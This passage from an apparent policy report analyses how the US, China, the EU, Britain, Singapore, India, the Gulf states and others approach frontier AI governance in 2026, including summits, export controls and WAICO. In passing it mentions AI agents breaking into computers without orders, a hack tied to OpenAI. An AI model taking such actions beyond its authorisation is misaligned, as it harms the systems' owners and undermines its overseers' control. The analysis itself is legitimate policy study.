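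Trump began to talk differently about safeguards in November, after his party's losses in the midterm elections. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. On 20 November, back from a meeting with Xi Jinping, he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that the two leaders would therefore set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details and was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages. It is hard to tell from these remarks whether he had become more worried about AI himself or was responding to voters' growing worry.

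### American positions

The American strategy is to stay ahead and limit China's access to what it needs to catch up. Trump explained why in September, when reporters asked about working with Xi on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

At home, the administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. The executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing of models. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Washington could therefore hardly promise another government that every American model will pass a test before release, because American law does not require one.

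At the November summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, Trump said that the United States opposed a certain kind of regulation "or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but reports differ on which kind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives the word as "globalist", while Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* gives it as "robust". "Globalist" would leave more room for a testing law passed by Congress, whereas "robust" would probably rule out strict domestic rules too. "Globalist" is more likely, since he had used the word at the UN. Either way, the rest of the sentence leaves little room for a verified limit on development.

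Washington is much more willing to impose controls on others. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November requires a licence for shipments of advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The government has also begun to control access to models. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that on 12 June Washington applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's latest models.

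American officials agree that they want to stay ahead but disagree about whether selling chips helps or hurts. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, has favoured sales to China, while Bessent has wanted tighter limits. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but he also warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." A wish to preserve the American lead can therefore justify either policy, and it did so within a single year. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes an easing of some chip controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, around the leaders' May summit.

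The November tightening also had a cause largely unrelated to AI accidents. Huang resigned from Nvidia that month over an affair with a woman US intelligence believes is a Chinese spy, an accusation China's foreign ministry calls groundless. According to the Reuters analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the administration's effort to close loopholes in the chip rules began with his resignation. The new rule is therefore poor evidence that the summer's incidents made Washington more hostile to Chinese access.

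Pax Silica, a grouping led by the United States, is the cooperative side of the same strategy. It aims to build supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure that depend less on China. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed its San Francisco Declaration, which covers the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Walt's theory would predict such a coalition among states alarmed by China, though access to American technology is also a good reason to join. Membership does little to restrict Washington's freedom at the frontier, because the declaration is about securing supplies rather than limiting what American laboratories may build.

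### Chinese fears

Chinese leaders speak more readily about the dangers of the technology itself. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the September summit, Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep it "under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its report is as close to an official text as outsiders usually get.

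These statements cover both misuse and loss of control, but they are very general. For example, a person who approves a training run and then leaves the system unsupervised for a month is in some sense in control of it. A government could endorse human control and still oppose any particular test of whether a developer has it.

China's other stated fear is exclusion. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, criticised "exclusive small circles", a reference to Pax Silica, for forcing countries to pick sides and helping a few powers monopolise technological advantages. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) quotes the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, as calling AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. American chip controls make the fear of exclusion easy to understand, whatever Beijing thinks about runaway AI.

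### Chinese positions

China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. Fu asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", with closer alignment of technical standards. His request contradicts Kratsios's position on almost every point. The disagreement predates the incidents of 2026; in April 2025, Camp and Bachman listed the UN's role as an obstacle to US-China cooperation.

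Requiring "consensus" would also protect China, because China could then block any rule it disliked. China can therefore support global governance while opposing a strong inspectorate. Like the United States, it did not join the Stubb-Støre call for international controls on frontier models.

China has also created its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World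 AI Cooperation Organization*).

It is debatable whether WAICO strengthens the UN or competes with it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a way to shape global governance outside the UN system. WAICO could support the UN's aims without belonging to it, and it also gives China a forum in which the United States is not a founding member.

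The benefits China has announced so far address its partners' fear of dependence more than any fear of losing control. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. China also plans cooperation centres with regional groupings such as the African Union. Analysts cited by Financial Express expect it to offer cheaper models and open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Two founding members, Indonesia and Brazil, are among the five countries to which American chip shipments now need a licence, which may make China's argument about exclusion more persuasive there.

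China's view of a slowdown is harder to establish. Xi promised in Shanghai to balance development and security, and Fu wanted countries to coordinate their AI development strategies, but neither proposed slowing frontier development. Their emphasis on development suggests that Beijing would resist a general pause, but it is not an explicit refusal. A cap would help China by restraining the American laboratories that are ahead, but it could also hurt China by making their lead permanent. Beijing therefore has good reason to keep quiet until it sees the terms.

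China objects to being the target of export controls, but it has also used them. After the rule of 16 November, its commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China has suspended its own export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina. Reuters finds that shipments of rare earths, which are vital to key industries, remain far below their level before the trade war worsened in 2025. Beijing presumably sees its own controls as retaliation, just as Washington sees its chip rules as defence.

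### What Chinese scholars say

Chinese scholars sometimes go further than their government. Researchers at Fudan University write that no country is immune to AI risks, and that preventing them may be a shared concern that goes beyond the two countries' geopolitical interests. This is close to the view of AI as a threat to all of humanity. Xi's statements in the summit accounts are more cautious, calling for coordination on safety without saying that it should take priority over the rest of the relationship.

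Other commentators focus on American conduct. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that the United States needed to deal with the friction its new chip rules had caused. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan, was more optimistic. He thought the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, and that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also argued that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Trump himself worries that refusing to sell older chips would have this effect.

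These views help explain the debate in China. They do not commit the government, but they are not fully independent of it either. Global Times is a party-owned newspaper, and Chinese academics have limited freedom to contradict official policy in public. The disagreements among these sources are probably more informative than the points on which they all repeat the official line.

### What the two leaders agreed in 2026

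In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which set a precedent for a limited military understanding. Camp and Bachman considered the agreement the most significant result of US-China talks on AI up to then and suggested building on it with a wider dialogue about military uses.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At the White House on 24 September, they added the channel for alerts about serious incidents. The dialogue was to cover both "risks and benefits" and to meet again by November, according to the White House statement quoted by Berkowitz. Trump played the subject down, telling reporters that he and Xi had not spent much time on it. But analysts cited in The News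 International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) considered the new channel more important in the long term than the extension of the tariff truce.

The two governments' September texts on AI nearly matched, but no such pair of texts followed the Shenzhen meeting in November. The main American account came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. These statements differ considerably. If a general orders an attack and AI-guided drones then choose their own targets, a human has started the operation, but no human takes part in many of the decisions that follow.

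VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention the military. This omission is weak evidence that China agreed to less than Bessent claimed, because Chinese summaries often leave out specifics. Reuters noted that the same account did not mention chip controls or the trade truce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found a similar gap in May, when the White House listed rare earths among the results and China's main statement did not name them. Still, until Beijing confirms the understanding, the public evidence for it is one American official's description of a private conversation.

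The two governments would also have to settle what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump's phrase "joint guardrails" is even vaguer. He may have meant the same military understanding, the dialogue that already existed, or something new.

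In the last news before the G20 summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the meeting in Miami on 14–15 December, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year and a chance to say what the guardrails are.

### Shared danger or cheap promises?

These agreements can be read as early cooperation against a shared threat, although the summer's incidents cannot explain why the talks began. Leaders on both sides now say that AI needs human control, and an alert channel is a sensible response to agents that break into computers without orders. But the leaders had already agreed to the talks in May, before the Hugging Face hack. By 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the hack, officials were already planning a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's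 *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The hack may have influenced what they discussed, since China's May announcement mentioned a dialogue but no incident channel.

Trump's words also fit this reading badly, since he called an AI takeover a hoax in the same month that he agreed to the channel. Bessent gave a reason for the talks that requires less agreement about AI. The Straits Times reports that he told an audience in New York the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A government can want to prevent misunderstanding because it fears the other's reaction to an accident, even if it thinks the accident itself would do little harm.

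A more sceptical reading is that both governments accept only measures that require no concessions. They have not agreed to mandatory testing, a capability threshold or a verified limit, and the American chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by Reuters, thinks the summits achieved Xi's goal of dragging things out and continuing to talk. Both leaders also had reasons unrelated to AI to look cooperative. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

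These agreements could still involve some concessions. A working alert channel would sometimes require a government to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Keeping humans in military decisions could also be a real sacrifice for China, because human approval takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The agreements demand little of either government at present mainly because so much about them is undefined. For example, neither has to send an unwelcome alert until they decide which incidents require one.

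The sceptical reading therefore explains the terms of the agreements better, while some shared concern helps to explain why AI was on the agenda. Agreements that demand little can still be useful if they lead to more demanding ones. The best evidence of this would be a step that is difficult for the side taking it, such as an American law that makes companies report serious incidents, a Chinese text that confirms the military understanding, or an alert about a failure that the other side had not already discovered.

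### The two governments compared

The table gives each government's position as of early December 2026. "Unclear" marks measures on which official statements leave the position open.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats named | Loss of its lead, Chinese cyber misuse, foreign control of its companies | Loss of human control, misuse, exclusion from technology |
| Strategy | Stay ahead, restrict China, build supply chains with partners | Develop its own industry, work through the UN and WAICO, keep talking to Washington |
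| Incident alerts | Supports a two-way channel with China | Supports a two-way channel with the United States |
| Shared testing methods | Expects an exchange with China | Supports safety coordination; details unclear |
| Common standards | Accepts general principles, rejects global governance | Supports closer alignment |
| Mandatory testing before release | Prefers voluntary testing | Unclear as an international rule |
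| Export and access controls | Imposes them on chips and some models | Opposes American controls, has used its own on minerals |
| Capability thresholds | Opposes international ones | Unclear |
| Verified limits on development | Opposes | Unclear; has not proposed a slowdown |
| International oversight body | Opposes | Supports a UN role based on consensus; powers unclear |

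## What do other states fear, and which measures do they support?

Most states rely on frontier models that they do not build. Their governments often fear that a system built abroad will do harm at home, that a foreign supplier or its government will cut off their access, and that they will never get a fair share of the benefits. Many governments have all three fears, even though the fears can be reasons to support opposite measures.

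### What each fear favours

A government worried about unsafe foreign systems wants to hear about accidents quickly and wants competent evaluators to test models before its citizens use them. It may also favour capability thresholds or a verified limit on development.

A government worried about dependence wants its own computing power and models, or at least a guarantee of access. It dislikes export controls because a supplier's government could use them to cut it off.

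Many poorer countries complain of exclusion, which is a different concern from losing access to an American model they already rely on. They lack the data centres and trained staff to make good use of such a model, and their governments ask for training, cheap computing power and a say in the rules.

| Fear | Measures it favours | Measures it makes harder to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems built abroad | Incident alerts, mandatory testing, capability thresholds, verified limits | Free release of the most capable models |
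| Dependence on foreign suppliers | National or joint development, guarantees of access | Export and access controls, limits that preserve the leaders' advantage |
| Exclusion from the benefits | Shared testing methods, training, an international body with seats for all | Export and access controls, standards that are expensive to meet |

The conflict between securing access and preventing misuse is clearest with open-weight models. Once a company publishes one, nobody can withdraw it. This protects dependent countries from being cut off, but it also means the model stays available if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. Incident alerts and shared testing methods cause the least conflict, because a country can benefit from both without anyone losing access to a model.

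The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain over a similar conflict. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under an AI version, countries that accept controls might be offered chips or models. It would be less useful to countries that could not build a frontier model anyway, since they would have little to give up in exchange.

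### The access restrictions of 2026

Twice in 2026, the US government showed its allies the risk of depending on American AI. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

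The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. The company considered the problem minor and said that other public models could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. If Anthropic's understanding is right, the US government acted on a fear of misuse that many foreign governments share, but its response targeted those governments' citizens.

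American users also got access back first. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for selected US companies and agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The controls lasted 18 days and left the company's other models available, so the direct harm abroad was probably limited. But they set a precedent, and University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats the episode as proof that an American order can remove a model from service and warns of the consequences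 for British infrastructure that relies on such a model.

The second restriction affected Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The British government told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September, the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1.

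Washington reversed the policy in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. LBC calls the original policy a ban, while Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* calls it a request. Whether it was legally binding may have mattered little to Britain, since Anthropic complied. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

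The June order mainly affected customers, but the later restriction also made it harder for a government to judge whether a foreign model was safe. Britain's dependence had left it less able to act on its fear of unsafe systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such problems could recur. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner", and the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

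### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed official statement of the fear of unsafe systems. Its preamble warns that the most capable general-purpose models could escape human control or help people develop chemical and biological weapons. The law presumes that a model poses such "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

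These duties apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, which gives the EU some control over models built elsewhere. Providers carry out the evaluations themselves and, unlike under a licensing scheme, do not need a regulator's approval before each release.

The EU also fears dependence. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) finds the same concern about sovereignty in Paris and Berlin as in London. The law's strict duties work against the investment by raising costs for the European developers it is meant to help.

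Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU and 16 percent said they were considering leaving or giving up AI development. Start-ups had a reason to sound alarmed while legislators were still drafting the law, so the figures may overstate what they would do. Even so, Tran describes how concern about competitiveness softened the text. Companies can invoke trade secrets to resist disclosure, and the final Act lets authorities demand only what is "strictly necessary".

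The EU joined the call for international control of frontier models in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A developer can avoid the EU's AI Act by keeping a dangerous model out of Europe, but an accident with that model could still affect Europeans. An international rule would also apply to such models.

### The United Kingdom

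UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that warnings about AI must be heeded. He warned in particular that safeguards could fail to keep up with the technology and that hostile states could use it to spread disinformation. Russia was his main example of such a state, according to the Otago Daily Times article *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. He also said that elected governments, not technology companies, should make the fundamental decisions.

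Britain wants to be useful to all sides, and Burnham has offered it as an "honest broker", citing its ties with Washington and Brussels and its decent relations with China and India. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. This would be difficult because the United States could block any G20 text. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) notes that a few hours before Burnham's offer, Trump had promised the same audience to resist attempts to rein in AI.

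Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends that Britain form "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during the G20 presidency. It could then make progress with a smaller group if the full G20 refused.

Britain has been clearest about wanting access to frontier models for testing. Burnham's office said that officials expected "full and total visibility" of new ones. In the same month, news emerged that Washington had told American companies to hold their models back. Britain regained access by lobbying the Trump administration. Because it needs American permission to test these models, Britain may hesitate, as a broker, to press the United States for binding rules.

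British ministers were already trying to reduce this dependence before June. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, she argued for greater "sovereign control" because five companies control 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. She did not want Britain to act alone. Sims, in the trade magazine *Security Matters*, quotes her plan to make Britain "an indispensable partner" by backing British companies and setting standards with other middle powers. The American restrictions later showed that the fear of dependence was well founded.

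### Singapore

Singapore has made the most specific proposal of any country here. At the General Assembly on 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan named three risks: autonomous systems escaping human control, rogue actors using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and economic, social and political upheaval. He asked countries to explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares this to the UN's climate convention. A framework convention establishes principles and institutions first and leaves most detailed obligations for later agreements, so states can join before settling the hardest questions.

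Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that would perform some functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states keep their nuclear commitments. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for humans to intervene when a system goes wrong. He proposed starting with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and fast cross-border reporting of serious incidents, which governments could do while they still disagreed about the rest.

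He opposed a halt because he thought it would fail. He said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. In the formula used earlier to score a verified limit, this view is a low estimate of compliance. Little can be inferred from it about how much Singapore fears an accident. A government with this view might support a limit if the United States and China accepted one first.

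IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that Singapore, like other countries, still wants AI's economic benefits despite Balakrishnan's warning. He insisted that any lasting arrangement give every state a meaningful role, including those without advanced models or much money. This demand serves Singapore's interest, since a small state has more influence in a body that includes every state than in a deal between two superpowers. It also makes the convention more attractive to developing countries.

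### India

India's leaders speak more about being excluded from AI than about losing control of it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025, argued there that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He also called for open-source systems. India has a large software industry but no leading frontier developer, so it too risks depending on foreign ones. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. An American order that barred foreigners from every Claude model would cut off most of those employees.

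India deals with this by keeping several partners. It works on AI with the United States, Japan and Australia through the Quad, and it has joined the American-led Pax Silica. It also presents itself as a voice for developing countries. Tran writes that during its G20 presidency in 2023, India moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

India clearly supports wider access and training. Its positions on capability thresholds and verified limits are unclear. It was not among the original signatories of the September call for control of frontier models, and Singapore was the only Asian country that was, but this is weak evidence that India opposes the call. India would probably find a strict limit hard to accept if it expected to build frontier models later. Shared testing would fit its aims better than a strict limit, as long as Indian institutions took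 part.

### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have the money and energy for large data centres, but they need American chips to fill them. They are therefore most exposed to export controls. The American framework of January 2025 would have imposed chip quotas on Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The Trump administration dropped that framework, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

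The Emirates aim to become an important host for other countries' AI. OpenAI and its partners have been building a data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of their Stargate project; a model of it appears in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This gave the Emirates safer access to American technology but less freedom to deal with China. They also fund their own open-weight models, called Falcon, which would keep working if an American supplier withdrew.

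Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Neither signed the September 2026 call when it was published. Both have good reason to oppose chip quotas, and a cap on development could lower the return on their data centres. Their positions on thresholds and verification are unclear.

The evidence for their fears is mostly business deals, which are weaker evidence than a speech or strategy document that names a threat. A ruler might build data centres because he worries about dependence, or simply because he wants to earn money from something other than oil.

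### The G77

The Group of 77 is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN and usually issue joint statements with China. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are members, so the group's positions overlap with theirs. Its main stated fear is exclusion. In the Havana Declaration of September 2023, the group rejected technological monopolies and said states dominant in digital technology should not use it to hold back other countries' development.

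The G77's strategy relies on numbers. Its 134 members make up about 69 percent of the General Assembly, enough for a two-thirds majority if they all vote together. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China introduced and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. But such a resolution does not oblige anyone to provide money or chips. The G77 can therefore win votes far more easily than it can get the resources it votes for, which is one reason China's offers of training through WAICO may appeal to its members.

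Developing countries also have reason to fear unsafe systems because many cannot test the models they import. Mandatory testing by the countries where developers are based would protect developing countries at little expense to them. They would be more wary of a standard that every user had to meet using its own experts, or of a safety rule that gave rich countries grounds to refuse them a model.

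The group agrees more easily on asking for resources than on limiting the technology. A member that sells computing power, as the Emirates do, would lose more from a cap than a member with no data centres. Singapore's proposal could help because it combines testing with a promise that every state will have a role, but a role without money or computing power would do little to reduce exclusion.

### Building frontier models together

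Middle powers could reduce their dependence by building their own frontier models. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Under the "bridge powers" proposal, which takes this idea furthest, technologically advanced countries outside the two superpowers would pool money, computing power and researchers to train frontier models that none of them could build separately.

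Members would have to commit funds for several years, choose where to put the data centres and give a joint laboratory authority over the research. In return, each would have guaranteed access to models that no foreign government could switch off. They would also learn from their own work how frontier systems behave, so they could better judge other developers' safety claims. If the models were good enough, the group would have something to offer or withhold in talks with Washington and Beijing.

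The obvious objection to the project is its cost. Britain's £1.6 billion for sovereign AI consists of £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware, according to Hansard. Private American investment in AI in 2024 was roughly fifty times as large. The comparison between public money and private investment is rough, but it suggests that ten countries each spending as much as Britain would still be far behind. The project would also need continued funding, since a model that matched the frontier one year would fall behind the next.

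Unity is just as difficult, and the two problems make each other worse. Suppose that a joint programme costs 60 units and that members divide the bill equally:

share per member = total cost ÷ number of members

With six members, each pays 10. If each values guaranteed access at 13, they all gain. If one leaves, the others pay 12 each and still gain. If a second leaves, the share rises to 15, which is more than access is worth to them, and the programme collapses. A superpower that wanted to stop it would need to tempt away only two members, for example with cheap chips or privileged access to its own models.

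The members would also have to decide who else may use the models they build. If they published the models, other countries could benefit without paying, and members would have less reason to stay. If they kept the models to themselves, developing countries would be shut out of another group, even though the programme is meant to reduce dependence.

The project might not end dependence either. It would almost certainly need American-designed chips at first, which Washington could refuse to license. Possible members such as the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold supplies in return, but European and Asian governments that rely on American protection would want to avoid confronting the United States.

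A successful programme could also change its members' positions on other measures. A country that has spent billions on a frontier laboratory has much more to lose from a verified limit, and the limit has to cover one more competitor. Supporters can reply that a third group of developers would have the standing to demand limits from the other two. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger would depend on whether members saw their models mainly as bargaining tools or as an industry.

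RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada both lack scale and should combine expertise, resources and standards to put AI to practical use. Joint deployment costs less than building a shared laboratory and creates fewer disputes about control. Both countries would still rely on foreign companies for the most capable models, unless they were willing to use weaker ones.

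### Staying between the powers

Other states try to benefit from the rivalry by not committing permanently to either side. Tran's paper calls them technological swing states, which have real technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on everyone else.

The argument starts from the fact that even developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules instead. The United States and China also cannot reliably check each other's abilities or promises. A third country with trusted auditors can gain influence over the rules by offering to do some of the checking. Nobody knows whose technology or standards will win, and an early commitment could be hard to reverse, so a government may do better by keeping its intentions vague.

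Tran uses case studies to compare how three countries' places in trade, technology and diplomatic networks relate to their policies. The paper uses network theory to interpret these positions but does no calculations with it.

South Korea has delayed and hedged. It makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips, by Tran's figures, and in 2024 it sent more than half of its chip exports to China, but it depends on the United States for its security. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust before committing billions elsewhere, but they depended on American goodwill. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

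Tran illustrates selective alignment with Singapore, which works with each power on particular tasks without joining either side. Singapore is a hub for undersea cables and data centres, and since 2019 it has published a governance framework that companies elsewhere have adopted. Because its strengths are in software, data rules and certification, it can change partners more easily than a country whose wealth is invested in chip factories.

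Tran calls India's strategy normative intermediation. India uses slogans such as "AI for All" to try to change what other governments think the rules are for, then adapts principles agreed with Western partners for countries with different needs. If a phrase about development becomes standard in international texts, richer states have to address it to be taken seriously.

The three cases are good evidence that such countries have choices, but less convincing evidence that ambiguity works. Tran chose countries with unusual strengths and included none that hedged and failed, so the comparison cannot show how often the strategy succeeds. Tran neither claims that the three governments planned these strategies nor offers a complete causal theory.

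South Korea's waivers don't fit well in an argument about opaque models, because the country's leverage came from chips, which engineers understand well. Tran also lists South Korea's trusted-partner status under the American chip framework among its responses to the threats of mid-2025, but by then Washington had already said it would rescind that framework.

Singapore's cooperation with Washington has since failed to spare it from the American chip rule of November 2026, which suggests that flexibility gives limited protection. Tran might reply that selective alignment is meant to bring influence over standards, and Singapore's UN proposal shows that it is still seeking that influence. The proposal does not yet show that other states will follow.

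Ambiguity can also delay agreements that might make these countries safer. A government waiting to see which side prevails will not want to be an early supporter of a capability threshold or a verified limit. If several swing states wait, each may conclude that the measure has too little support to be worth backing, even if all of them would prefer it to having no measure.

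## How are positions measured from documents, speeches and votes?

An analyst can describe what Singapore or Britain wants by reading a few speeches closely. Doing this for all 193 UN members would take far longer, and another analyst might read the same speeches differently. Political scientists studying parties and parliaments have developed methods that others can repeat and check. Some methods sort texts into categories, and others estimate each state's ideal point, the location of its most preferred outcome on a scale.

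| Method | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | A codebook and at least two trained readers | A position on each measure, with the passage behind it | Large collections, because reading is slow |
| Automated text comparison | Digital texts and descriptions of themes | How much each text discusses each theme | Whether the writer is for or against |
| Scaling of speeches | Many speeches on one subject in one language | A place for each speaker on a scale | What the scale means |
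| Scaling of votes | Many recorded votes on which states divide | Ideal points with margins of error | Dissent from texts adopted by consensus |

### Hand coding

Researchers first choose the documents and write a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples. If the policy is mandatory testing before release, "support" might mean a call for a legal duty to test, and "condition" might mean support that depends on an exemption for small companies. "Oppose" would require an explicit rejection. A document that never mentions testing needs a separate category, because silence differs from abstaining.

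Two people then code the same sample of passages without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the researchers rewrite the definitions and try again before coding the rest. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people guessing would also agree some of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

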